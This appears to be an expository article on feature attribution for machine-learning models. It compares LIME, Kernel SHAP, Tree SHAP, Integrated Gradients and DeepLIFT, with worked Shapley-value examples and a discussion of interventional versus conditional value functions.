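# Model-agnostic and model-specific, additive and non-additive feature attribution methods

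## What feature attribution is and how its methods are sorted

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring each input feature for its part in that prediction, or by picking out a few features as the ones that mattered. A machine-learning model is a function fitted to data. Its input is a list of features, such as the income and age of a loan applicant, the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence. Its prediction is usually a number, such as a credit score or the probability that the photograph shows a dog.

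Lenders in the United States have a legal reason to want such scores. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*). A lender can read these factors off the coefficients of a short linear formula, but not off a neural network or a sum of several hundred decision trees. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods for such models, but the methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

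Most of these methods can be classified by the model access they need and by whether they are additive. A model-agnostic method only sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, while a model-specific method uses gradients, activations, weights or tree structure. A method is additive if its scores sum to the model's output, and non-additive otherwise. Both distinctions are harder to apply than they seem, because a method can need a model's internals and still return a result that does not depend on them, and "additive" has at least four meanings in the literature.

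### Baselines, masks and a worked model

Most attributions depend on a comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of contributions relative to a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of the features. They reason that people who blame an outcome on a cause compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. For an image classifier, they use a black image as the baseline. For a text model, they replace each word's embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent the word, with zeros. Other users take the average of the training data as the baseline, or compare the input with a sample of other inputs and average the results.

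Many methods also switch features off a few at a time. A mask is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features keep their value and which count as absent. The method's designer decides what "absent" means. LIME, one of the best-known methods, deletes absent words from a text and replaces absent patches of an image with the average of the neighbouring pixels. The value function is the rule that determines what the model outputs when only some features are present. The simplest such rule puts the baseline value wherever the mask has a zero.

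A small model shows how this works:

f(x1, x2, x3) = 2·x1 + 4·x2·x3

The input to explain is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). The output is 6 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so there are 6 units to account for. The eight possible masks give these outputs:

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| x1 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 |
| x1, x2 | 2 |
| x1, x3 | 2 |
| x2, x3 | 4 |
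| x1, x2, x3 | 6 |

The feature x1 adds 2 whatever else is present. Alone, x2 and x3 add nothing, but together they add 4. This is an interaction, an effect of several features that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Removing one feature at a time from the full input gives drops of 2, 4 and 4, which sum to 10. Splitting the joint 4 evenly between x2 and x3 gives the three features 2 each, which sums to 6. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, gives the same even split. It averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features can be added. Feature x2 adds 4 in the half of the orders where x3 is already present and 0 in the rest, so its average is 2. Both sets of numbers are correct, but the drops measure what the model loses without each feature, while the Shapley values divide a fixed total among the features.

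The baseline matters just as much. If we keep the same model and prediction but change the baseline to (0, 1, 0), the model's output at the baseline is still 0, so there are still 6 units to explain. But x2 now has the same value in the baseline and the input, so it gets no credit, and the scores become 2, 0 and 4.

### Degrees of access

Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, make the usual distinction between model-agnostic methods, which can use only a model's inputs and outputs, and model-specific methods, which use its internal structure, such as the weights of a linear model or the cut-offs of a decision tree. In practice, there are several degrees of access to a model.

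Some methods need only the model's outputs. LIME masks the input in many ways and fits a small linear model to the resulting outputs. Kernel SHAP does the same with weights that make the fit return Shapley values, and Shapley sampling estimates those values from random orderings of the features. Occlusion covers part of the input and records the drop in the output, while RISE averages the outputs over many random masks. Anchors looks for a rule, such as "these two words are present", that almost always keeps the prediction the same. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes the common procedure as sampling data, intervening on it, getting the predictions and aggregating them.

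Other methods need gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each feature. A saliency map shows these slopes, and Integrated Gradients averages them along a straight line from baseline to input. Both require a differentiable model and access to its gradients, but the user need not look at any weights. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation need more access, because they use a neural network's activations and weights to pass scores back layer by layer. Grad-CAM draws a heat map from the last convolutional layer of an image network, and some users read the attention weights of a language model as scores. Tree SHAP works only on decision trees and computes Shapley values from their splits and leaves.

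The label "model-specific" covers both methods that work on any differentiable function and methods that work on only one type of layer. For this reason, Sokol and Flach proposed a middle level, "model-class specific", as Speith (2022) reports in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*. In *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2021) makes the more basic objection that what counts as specific changes as the leading models change. He asks where to put a method that applies to all known models but not to all possible ones.

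### What the result depends on

A method can need access to a model's internals without its scores depending on how the model is implemented. Two models are functionally equivalent if they return the same output for every input, however they compute it. A method has implementation invariance if it gives the same scores for any two such models. Methods that use only outputs have this property, apart from sampling noise, because equivalent models return identical outputs.

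Gradients also don't depend on how a model is implemented. The slope of a function at a point is a property of the function, and the chain rule guarantees that calculating it layer by layer gives the same result as calculating it directly. A user without gradient access could even estimate the slope by slightly changing each feature and querying the model again. Integrated Gradients is therefore model-specific in the access it requires, but its result is as independent of the implementation as that of any model-agnostic method.

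DeepLIFT and relevance propagation replace slopes with finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give a counterexample with two tiny networks that use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0.

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x1 is below 1, where both networks output 0, so f and g are the same function. Both output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of 1.5 and x2 a score of −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for f but 2 and −1 for g. Each pair of scores sums to 1, so checking the total would not reveal the difference.

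Trees show the same effect. Tree SHAP has a "path-dependent" variant, which handles absent features by weighting each branch by the share of training data that went down it. Filom and colleagues built two decision trees that compute the same function and fit the data about equally well. For a non-negligible part of the data, the path-dependent variant ranked a different feature first in each tree. When they computed Shapley values from the input-output function alone, the values were the same for both trees. A proof in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) contains a more extreme pair, where x1 gets a positive score in one tree and a negative score in the other.

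How much implementation invariance matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues require it of every attribution method, since training can arrive at either of two equivalent sets of weights by an accident of initialisation. That seems right for the loan applicant, whose reasons for rejection should not depend on the order of splits in a tree. The requirement is less obviously right for an engineer who wants to know how a particular network works. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar says the biggest strength of model-specific methods is the chance to learn about the model itself.

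### Four meanings of "additive"

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the definition that most later work cites. They treat an explanation as a simple stand-in for the model, and they call a method additive if the stand-in is linear in the mask:

g(z) = φ0 + φ1·z1 + … + φM·zM

Here z is the mask, each φi is the score of feature i, and φ0 is a constant. They counted six existing methods in this class, including LIME, DeepLIFT and relevance propagation. The definition fixes only the form of the stand-in, not how well it must match the model.

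Completeness requires the scores to sum to the model's output minus its baseline output. It is called efficiency in game theory, summation-to-delta in the work on DeepLIFT, and local accuracy in Lundberg and Lee, who state it as the stand-in g matching the model at the explained input. Sarpong and Commey call a method additive if it aims for completeness, so the two common definitions of "additive" differ. Completeness does not make the stand-in accurate at other inputs. In the worked model, the scores 2, 2 and 2 are complete, but when only x1 and x2 are present, the stand-in gives 4 and the model gives 2.

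LIME is linear in the mask by construction but does not guarantee completeness. If a LIME-style fit on the worked model uses all eight masks and divides a mask's weight by three for each feature it removes, least squares gives scores of 2, 3 and 3 and a constant of −2.25. The scores sum to 8 and the stand-in's output at the explained input is 5.75, but both should be 6. In *Can I Trust You More?*, Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) identify this leftover error as the drawback of linear LIME.

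A model can also be additive itself. A generalized additive model is a sum of functions of one feature each, and those functions can be nonlinear. Attribution methods disagree much less on such a model. For a given baseline, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and removing one feature at a time all give the same scores. The worked model is not additive in this sense because of the term 4·x2·x3.

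The remaining meaning of "additive" is an axiom that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores should be the sums of their scores. Shapley values satisfy this axiom. In the worked model, 2·x1 gets (2, 0, 0), 4·x2·x3 gets (0, 2, 2), and their sum gets (2, 2, 2). Gradients also satisfy it, since the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, but they are not complete. The slopes at the input are 2, 4 and 4, which total 10 rather than 6. Multiplying each slope by its feature's value, a method called gradient × input, gives the same scores here.

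### The two-by-two table

The table sorts methods by what they need from the model and by whether their scores are meant to sum to its output. An asterisk marks a debatable placement.

| | Additive | Non-additive |
|---|---|---|
| **Model-agnostic** | Kernel SHAP, Shapley sampling, LIME* | Occlusion, RISE, Anchors |
| **Model-specific** | Tree SHAP*, Integrated Gradients*, DeepLIFT*, layer-wise relevance propagation* | Saliency maps, gradient × input, Grad-CAM, attention weights |

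LIME is in the additive column because of its form, though a strict reader who requires completeness would remove it. Tsang and colleagues also list LIME as additive, but they put Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT in a separate class of "sensitivity" methods. The scores from these two methods sum exactly to the output difference, while LIME's need not, so the grouping is the reverse of what the scores would suggest. It makes some sense as a description of how the scores are computed, since Integrated Gradients does use slopes. Relevance propagation is a smaller exception to completeness, because its scores sum to the output itself, which equals the difference only when the baseline output is zero.

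The division between model-agnostic and model-specific methods is not always clear. Carrillo and colleagues list Shapley values as model-agnostic and Tree SHAP as model-specific, though the two can compute the same quantity. Lundberg and Lee avoid this problem by treating SHAP values as a quantity to estimate, with some estimators that work on any model and others for particular model types. Molnar shows in *Methods Overview* that the categories can overlap even for linear regression. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value and subtracting the average of that product over the data gives the Shapley value, which most people class as model-agnostic.

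### Criticism of the taxonomies

Søgaard examined ten taxonomies of interpretability methods and found every one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. One redundancy arises when a taxonomy separates model-agnostic from model-specific methods and also post-hoc from built-in ones. All model-agnostic methods work on a finished model, so any category for methods that are both model-agnostic and built-in must be empty. Six methods appeared in more than one of the surveys, and the surveys classified four of them differently. Speith found similar conflicts among eleven papers. One paper grouped DeepLIFT with methods that exploit the model's structure and Integrated Gradients with methods that perturb the input, while another classified DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients as gradient-based.

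Søgaard's replacement drops both distinctions in the table. It separates local methods from global ones, which fit parameters to a sample, and forward methods from those that run a backward pass through the network. LIME is hard to classify in this scheme too. It fits a linear model by minimising an objective, which makes it global by Søgaard's definition, yet he lists it as local.

Sarpong and Commey, whose survey appeared in July 2026, sort methods by five mathematical choices instead:

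- the value function, which settles what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference, their word for the baseline
- the path along which a method such as Integrated Gradients collects slopes
- the perturbation distribution, which settles which altered inputs count as nearby
- the conservation rule, by which a method such as relevance propagation passes a quantity back through the layers

Their central claim is that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They conclude that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices.

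This explains relationships between methods that the two-by-two table cannot. Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP are in different rows, but they estimate the same numbers when they use the same value function and reference data. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are both complete and agree on the worked model, but they can differ on other models. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller value all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each feature one half. They call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

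The survey also has a large matrix showing which methods satisfy which axioms, but some entries should be read with care. Sarpong and Commey credit Tree SHAP with implementation invariance without conditions, but the trees of Filom and colleagues are a counterexample for the path-dependent variant. They mark implementation invariance as conditional for DeepLIFT in the matrix, but in another table they credit DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with it, even though that rule gives f and g different scores in the example above.

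## LIME and Kernel SHAP, which need only the model's outputs

LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a linear formula to the model's outputs on masked inputs. The procedure is the same for a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a model on a company's server that only returns predictions. They differ mainly in how much weight each masked input gets in the fit, which the user chooses in LIME and a fixed rule sets in Kernel SHAP.

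### How LIME builds an explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME on the idea that even a complicated model may behave almost linearly near a single input. The user first chooses the parts that the explanation will score, which can differ from the features the model reads. For a text classifier that reads word embeddings, LIME scores whole words, and for an image network it scores patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then takes four steps:

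1. Draw random masks. For each mask, LIME picks how many parts to keep and then which ones.
2. Turn each mask into an altered input without the absent parts, and query the model for its output.
3. Give each altered input a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ is a width that the user sets. A smaller σ makes the weight fall faster with distance.
4. Fit a linear formula that uses at most K parts. LIME picks the parts with the lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then finds their coefficients by weighted least squares.

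The limit K keeps the explanation short enough to read. Most of the running time is spent querying the model. With 5,000 masks, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

The worked model is small enough to use all eight masks. If they all have equal weight, least squares gives this formula:

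g(z) = −1 + 2·z1 + 2·z2 + 2·z3

The formula gives 5 at the explained input, while the model outputs 6. It also misses by 1 at each of the other seven masks, because no linear formula can reproduce the joint effect of x2 and x3. The closeness weights in the previous section gave scores of 2, 3 and 3. Both fits used the same model, input and masks, so the choice of weights alone moved the score of x2 from 2 to 3. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME sets its closeness weights by rule of thumb.

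Explanations also vary with the random draw of masks. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples carry little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, lists the sampling step among the sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two problems that more samples cannot fix. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", the label does not depend on any particular patch of the image, so patch scores cannot explain it. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear formula will fit it well there. They suggest measuring how well the formula matches the model on the sampled masks and showing users the result alongside the scores.

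Even a rough fit can expose a serious fault in a model. The LIME paper describes a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that would not carry over to other texts.

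### The Shapley value and why it is unique

The Shapley value dates from 1953, when Lloyd Shapley proposed it as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. For a model, the players are the features and the earnings are the output. The three features of the worked model can arrive in six orders, and each feature's score is its average effect over them:

| Order of arrival | x1 adds | x2 adds | x3 adds |
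|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2** | **2** | **2** |

Many orders share the same calculation, since only the set of earlier arrivals matters. Grouping them gives the usual formula for d features:

φi = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

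The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. For x2, the four sets contribute 0, 0, 4/6 and 4/3, which again sum to 2.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and the dummy property. Linearity means that a feature's score for a sum of models is the sum of its scores for each model. Symmetry means that two features with interchangeable effects get equal scores, and the dummy property means that a feature that never changes the output gets a score of zero.

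Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, which can be illustrated by splitting the worked model into 2·x1 and 4·x2·x3. In the second piece, x1 has no effect, so the dummy property gives it zero. Features x2 and x3 are interchangeable, so symmetry and completeness give them 2 each. By linearity, the attributions for the two pieces, (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2), add to (2, 2, 2). Every value function splits into pieces like these, each contributing a fixed amount when certain features are all present, so the four properties determine the attributions uniquely.

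Lundberg and Lee restated the result for additive explanation models, using three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** their name for completeness.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the explained input gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever else is present, its score does not fall.

For a given value function, the Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy all three properties, so LIME's usual weights violate local accuracy, consistency or both. The theorem does not determine which value function to use.

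### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP drops LIME's limit K and replaces the closeness weight with the Shapley kernel:

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|) ]

M is the number of features, |z| is the number present in the mask, and C(M, |z|) is the number of masks of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty mask and the full mask, which forces the stand-in to match the model at both. With ten features, a mask that keeps one feature has 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. A mask that keeps nine features has the same weight as a mask that keeps one, whereas LIME's closeness weight is high only for masks near the full input.

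With three features, the six masks between the ends all have a weight of 1/3. The constant must be 0, the scores must sum to 6, and least squares then gives 2, 2 and 2:

| Features present | Model's output | Stand-in's output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x1, x2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| x1, x3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| x2, x3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
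| x1, x2, x3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The stand-in matches the model exactly at the explained input and the baseline, but is wrong by 2 on four of the six masks between them. Any other division of the 6 units would make the total squared error larger. The equal-weight fit was off by 1 everywhere, so Kernel SHAP removes the error at the explained input and the baseline but has larger errors on those four masks.

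### Cost and sampling error

Calculating the scores exactly requires the model's output for every mask, and d features have 2^d masks. That is 1,024 masks for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. Users can reduce the number by grouping features. For example, one standard image benchmark splits each picture into 16 patches, so computing all 65,536 outputs is feasible. If there are still too many masks, users have to estimate the scores from a sample of them.

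The simplest estimator draws random orders and averages what each feature adds. In the worked model, x2 adds either 0 or 4, so the standard error of its score is 2 after one order and 0.2 after a hundred. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. Kernel SHAP makes better use of each query because every output enters the regression for all the scores. *Shapley Values* (2025) compares the two approaches on a model with ten features. Random orders gave the smaller spread for the same number of draws, but each of those draws needed twenty queries, while each Kernel SHAP draw needed two. The comparison therefore favours Kernel SHAP when the number of queries is the main limit.

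Both versions in that comparison used paired sampling, which queries every mask together with its complement, the mask that keeps exactly the features the first one removes. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, found that pairing cut their estimator's error by a factor of about four or more at every sample size they tried. The reason was unclear until 2026, when Fumagalli, Witter and Musco proved in *PolySHAP* that Kernel SHAP with pairing gives exactly the same scores as a larger regression that includes a term for every pair of features.

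*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general explanation. Any value function is the sum of an odd part, half the difference between the outputs for a mask and its complement, and an even part, half their sum. The Shapley value depends only on the odd part, and pairing each mask with its complement keeps the even part from affecting the fit. In the table above, the stand-in is 2 too high both when only x2 is present and when only x1 and x3 are present. These errors cancel in the difference, so the stand-in still gets the odd part right.

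Pairing a mask with its complement does not always help, since the pair carries less independent information than two separate draws. *Adalina* (2026) shows that, for its own sampling estimator, pairing improves accuracy only if the product of a mask's value and its complement's value is positive on average, and can otherwise make the estimate worse.

Several recent estimators reach a given accuracy with fewer queries:

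- **Leverage SHAP** gives every mask size the same chance of selection, whereas Kernel SHAP's usual sampling favours very small and very large masks. Musco and Witter proved that a number of queries roughly proportional to d·log d yields a fit almost as good as one from all the masks. With ten queries per feature on a dataset about crime in US communities, the median squared error relative to the true scores was 8.8% for plain Kernel SHAP, 1.6% for the optimised version in the SHAP software library and 0.9% for Leverage SHAP. Across eight datasets, it had about half the error of the optimised version.
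- **PolySHAP** adds interaction terms to the regression and then divides each term equally among its features. On the worked model it would find the term 4·z2·z3 and give 2 units to each feature.
- **OddSHAP** fits only the odd part. It uses a quick tree model to guess which interactions matter and includes those in the regression. With 10,000 queries, its error was between 6 and 62 times smaller than Leverage SHAP's on the problems that Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues plotted. Below about ten queries per feature, it falls back on the tree model alone and loses most of this advantage.
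- **ShapleyOG** chooses each new pair of masks in light of the outputs so far.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model of the value function to choose the pair of masks expected to be most informative about the Shapley values, whereas the other estimators fix their sampling scheme in advance. In tests on 15 problems with 13 to 111 features, ShapleyOG had the lowest pooled error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 queries. It sometimes matched OddSHAP's accuracy with about half as many queries. Choosing the masks takes up to about 15 minutes for the larger problems at the largest budget. OddSHAP therefore reaches the same accuracy sooner if a query takes 0.01 seconds, but ShapleyOG is faster if a query takes 0.1 seconds or more. ShapleyOG came second or third on some problems with 20 or fewer features, and Rundel and colleagues do not know why.

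These tests measure how close an estimate is to the exact Shapley values of a chosen value function. They cannot show whether that function was a sensible choice, and this choice often affects the scores more than sampling error does.

### Simulating an absent feature

Three rules for filling in absent features are common. Here x is the explained input, S is the set of present features, b is a baseline and X is a random input from the data:

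- **Fixed baseline:** v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest). This is the rule behind all the worked-model scores so far.
- **Interventional average:** v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]. Absent features take values from random data points, whatever the present features are. Many papers call this the marginal average.
- **Conditional average:** v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. The average covers only data points that match the explained input on the present features.

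The two averages agree when the features are independent but generally differ when they are correlated. Suppose that each feature of the worked model is 0 or 1 with equal probability, that x1 and x2 are always equal, and that x3 is independent of both. The explained input is still (1, 1, 1):

| Rule | Output with no features present | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
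| Interventional average | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Conditional average | 2 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

Each row contains exact Shapley values for the same prediction. The conditional and interventional averages both start from the average output of 2, which leaves only 4 units to divide. The conditional average gives x1 a higher score than the interventional average does because the value of x1 reveals the value of x2. The conditional average also gives x1 and x2 equal scores, although they enter the model's formula in different ways.

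Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional average, which is hard to compute. They approximated it with the interventional average by assuming that features are independent. Assuming the model is also linear lets them replace all the random inputs with a single average input. In practice, Kernel SHAP therefore usually computes something other than SHAP values as originally defined.

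*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) uses a toy hiring model to show how much the scores can depend on the rule for absent features. The model recommends every male applicant for a job at a moving company and ignores whether applicants can lift heavy objects. In the example's data, 90% of applicants are male and every good lifter is male. For a man who lifts well, the conditional average gives 0.05 each to being male and to lifting, while the interventional average gives 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting. If absent features take any possible value with equal probability, the scores are 0.50 for being male and 0 for lifting.

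They also show that an interventional score is the average of the scores against each reference input separately. A user can therefore attach a confidence interval to it, which matters because software often averages over a small sample of references. It also means that the scores explain the prediction in contrast to a chosen group. For example, a rejected loan applicant could be compared with approved applicants instead of with everyone. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) lists a related rule that uses only data points with a particular model output, and classifies it as a mixture of attribution and contrastive explanation.

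This freedom weakens the uniqueness argument for Shapley values. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that the many value functions in use give such different results that they render "the uniqueness result meaningless". They favour the fixed baseline and prove a separate uniqueness result for it.

### The dispute over correlated features

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the case for the interventional average with a model that simply returns its first feature, f(x1, x2) = x1. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always have the same value. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to explain:

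| Features present | Interventional average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 1 |

The interventional scores are 0.5 and 0. The conditional scores are both 0.25, so x2 gets half of the credit even though the model ignores it. The dummy property still holds for the conditional value function, which changes when x2 is present, but not for the model.

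Janzing and colleagues base their argument on the difference between observing a value and setting it. An analyst who observes x2 = 1 can infer that x1 is also 1, but setting the model's second input to 1 doesn't change the first. A program's inputs cause its output, however the real-world features affect one another, so an explanation of the program should measure the effect of setting inputs. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's definition was wrong, but the approximation in their software was right. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop others from "improving" the software with better estimates of the conditional average.

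Sundararajan and Najmi add practical objections to the conditional average. They trained a linear model on ten features of 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of them. The conditional average still gave scores to the other seven. It also fails to distinguish between features when data are sparse. If every value in the explained input is unique in the dataset, then fixing any one feature leaves only that input to average over. Whichever feature is fixed first gets all the credit, and each feature is first equally often, so they all get the same score. Smoothing the data avoids this, but the scores then depend on the amount of smoothing.

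The main objection to the interventional average is that it uses the model's outputs on inputs that could never occur. In the example above, it uses the output at (1, 0), although x1 and x2 are always equal. With real data, it might combine the height of an adult with the age of a toddler. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues point out that training doesn't constrain a model's outputs on such combinations, so they may be arbitrary.

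They tested the problem on artificial data with 20 features that normally all cluster around the same value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of cases, the first five features clustered around the opposite value, and a model learned to flag these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. With the interventional average, about a quarter of the explanations failed this test when the data had almost no noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. The conditional average made far fewer errors. However, the test favors the conditional average. The interventional average has difficulty with features that are almost copies of one another, especially when a broken correlation defines the outliers. The experimenters also knew the exact distribution of the data, which the conditional average requires. In practice, users have to estimate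 that distribution, and Frye and colleagues had to train separate models to do so.

Frye and colleagues also argue that models that behave identically in use should get the same scores. If x1 and x2 are always equal, the models f = x1 and f = x2 make the same prediction for every input that can occur. The conditional average gives both models the same scores, while the interventional average gives all the credit to x1 in the first model and to x2 in the second. Frye and colleagues add that people can build models that look harmless under explanations that rely on unrealistic inputs.

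They also found that conditional scores reflect how much each feature can help predict the outcome. They trained a random forest on a survey of drug use to predict whether someone had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They then trained a new forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results matched the original forest's conditional scores, averaged over the dataset.

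The two sides are partly answering different questions. An engineer who wants to know which inputs a program uses needs an unused input to score zero, and only the interventional average or a fixed baseline guarantees that. A researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about an outcome can reasonably give credit to a feature that the model ignores. *InstaSHAP* (2025) supports the researcher's approach, arguing that the alternatives put too much emphasis on the algebra of the model and too little on the statistics of the data. In a fairness audit, the conditional average can suggest that a model uses a protected attribute when it does not, while the interventional average can miss a model that reconstructs the attribute from other features.

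*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach, which accounts for how features affect one another in the real world. If education affects income and a model uses only income, the method credits education for its indirect effect. It reports direct and indirect effects separately, but the user has to know at least roughly which features cause which.

### Where these methods fit

LIME and Kernel SHAP are most useful when the user cannot inspect the model's internals or does not know what kind of model it is. They also suit systems that combine several kinds of model, such as a neural network whose output feeds a set of decision trees, because no method designed for one model type covers the whole system. Users can also apply both methods to language models, fitting a linear model to the parts of a prompt. When the model is a known set of decision trees, Tree SHAP can compute exact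 Shapley values without sampling masks.

A method that works on any model also lets users compare different models on the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues showed people explanations from pairs of text classifiers and asked which classifier would do better on new data. Non-experts could pick the better one, even though it had the lower validation accuracy. A fair comparison needs both explanations to use the same features, the same way of representing absent features and the same reference data, with enough queries to make the sampling error smaller than the gap between the models' scores.

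## Tree SHAP, which reads the structure of decision trees

Tree SHAP calculates exact Shapley values for decision trees. Its running time depends on the size of the trees and does not double with each added feature. In a decision tree, each split compares one feature with a threshold and sends the input down one of two branches, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Random forests average the numbers from many trees, and gradient-boosted models add them up.

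Shapley values are linear, so the scores for an ensemble are the sums or averages of the scores for its trees, and Tree SHAP can treat each tree separately. When its inputs are all 0 or 1, the worked model is an ensemble of two trees. One outputs 2 if x1 is 1, and the other outputs 4 if x2 and x3 are both 1. A feature's score is zero for any tree that does not split on it. A path of ten splits involves at most ten features, even if the model has 100.

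### Following all masks down the tree together

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) first describes a slow way to calculate the scores. To get a tree's output for one mask, the method starts at the root. At a split on a present feature, it follows the same branch as the explained input. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of the split's training data that went down it. The output is the weighted sum of the values at the leaves reached. Repeating this for every mask takes on the order of T·L·2^M steps for T trees with up to L leaves each and M features.

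Tree SHAP avoids the repetition because the Shapley formula weights a mask only by its size. The algorithm only needs to record how much weight reaches each leaf from masks of each size, not which masks reach it. For ten features, that means tracking eleven sizes instead of 1,024 masks.

Take a model of two features that outputs 1 only if x1 = x2 = 1. In the training data, 40% of cases have both features, 10% have only x1, 10% have only x2 and 40% have neither. The tree splits on x1 first. Half of the cases have x1 = 1, and 80% of those also have x2 = 1. For the input (1, 1), the masks send these weights to the one leaf that holds a 1:

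| Features present | Size of mask | Weight reaching the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| x2 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| x1, x2 | 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

A product with one factor for each feature on the path holds the totals for all sizes:

(0.5 + y)·(0.8 + y) = 0.4 + 1.3·y + y²

The power of y is the number of features present. The algorithm multiplies in a factor at each split on the way down. At the leaf, it scores each feature by dividing out that feature's factor. Dividing out the factor for x1 leaves 0.8 + y, which gives a weight of 0.8 when x2 is absent and 1 when it is present. With two features, both cases count equally in the Shapley formula, so the average is 0.9. Adding x1 raises its weight from 0.5 to 1, so its score is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The same steps give x2 a score of 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. The scores sum to 0.6, the difference between the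 output of 1 and the average output of 0.4.

A leaf at depth D has at most D features to score, and dividing out each factor takes up to D steps, so the running time is O(T·L·D²). For 1,000 full trees of depth 10 over 100 features, this takes about 10^8 steps, compared with roughly 10^36 for the slow method. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a model of this size in 0.08 seconds.

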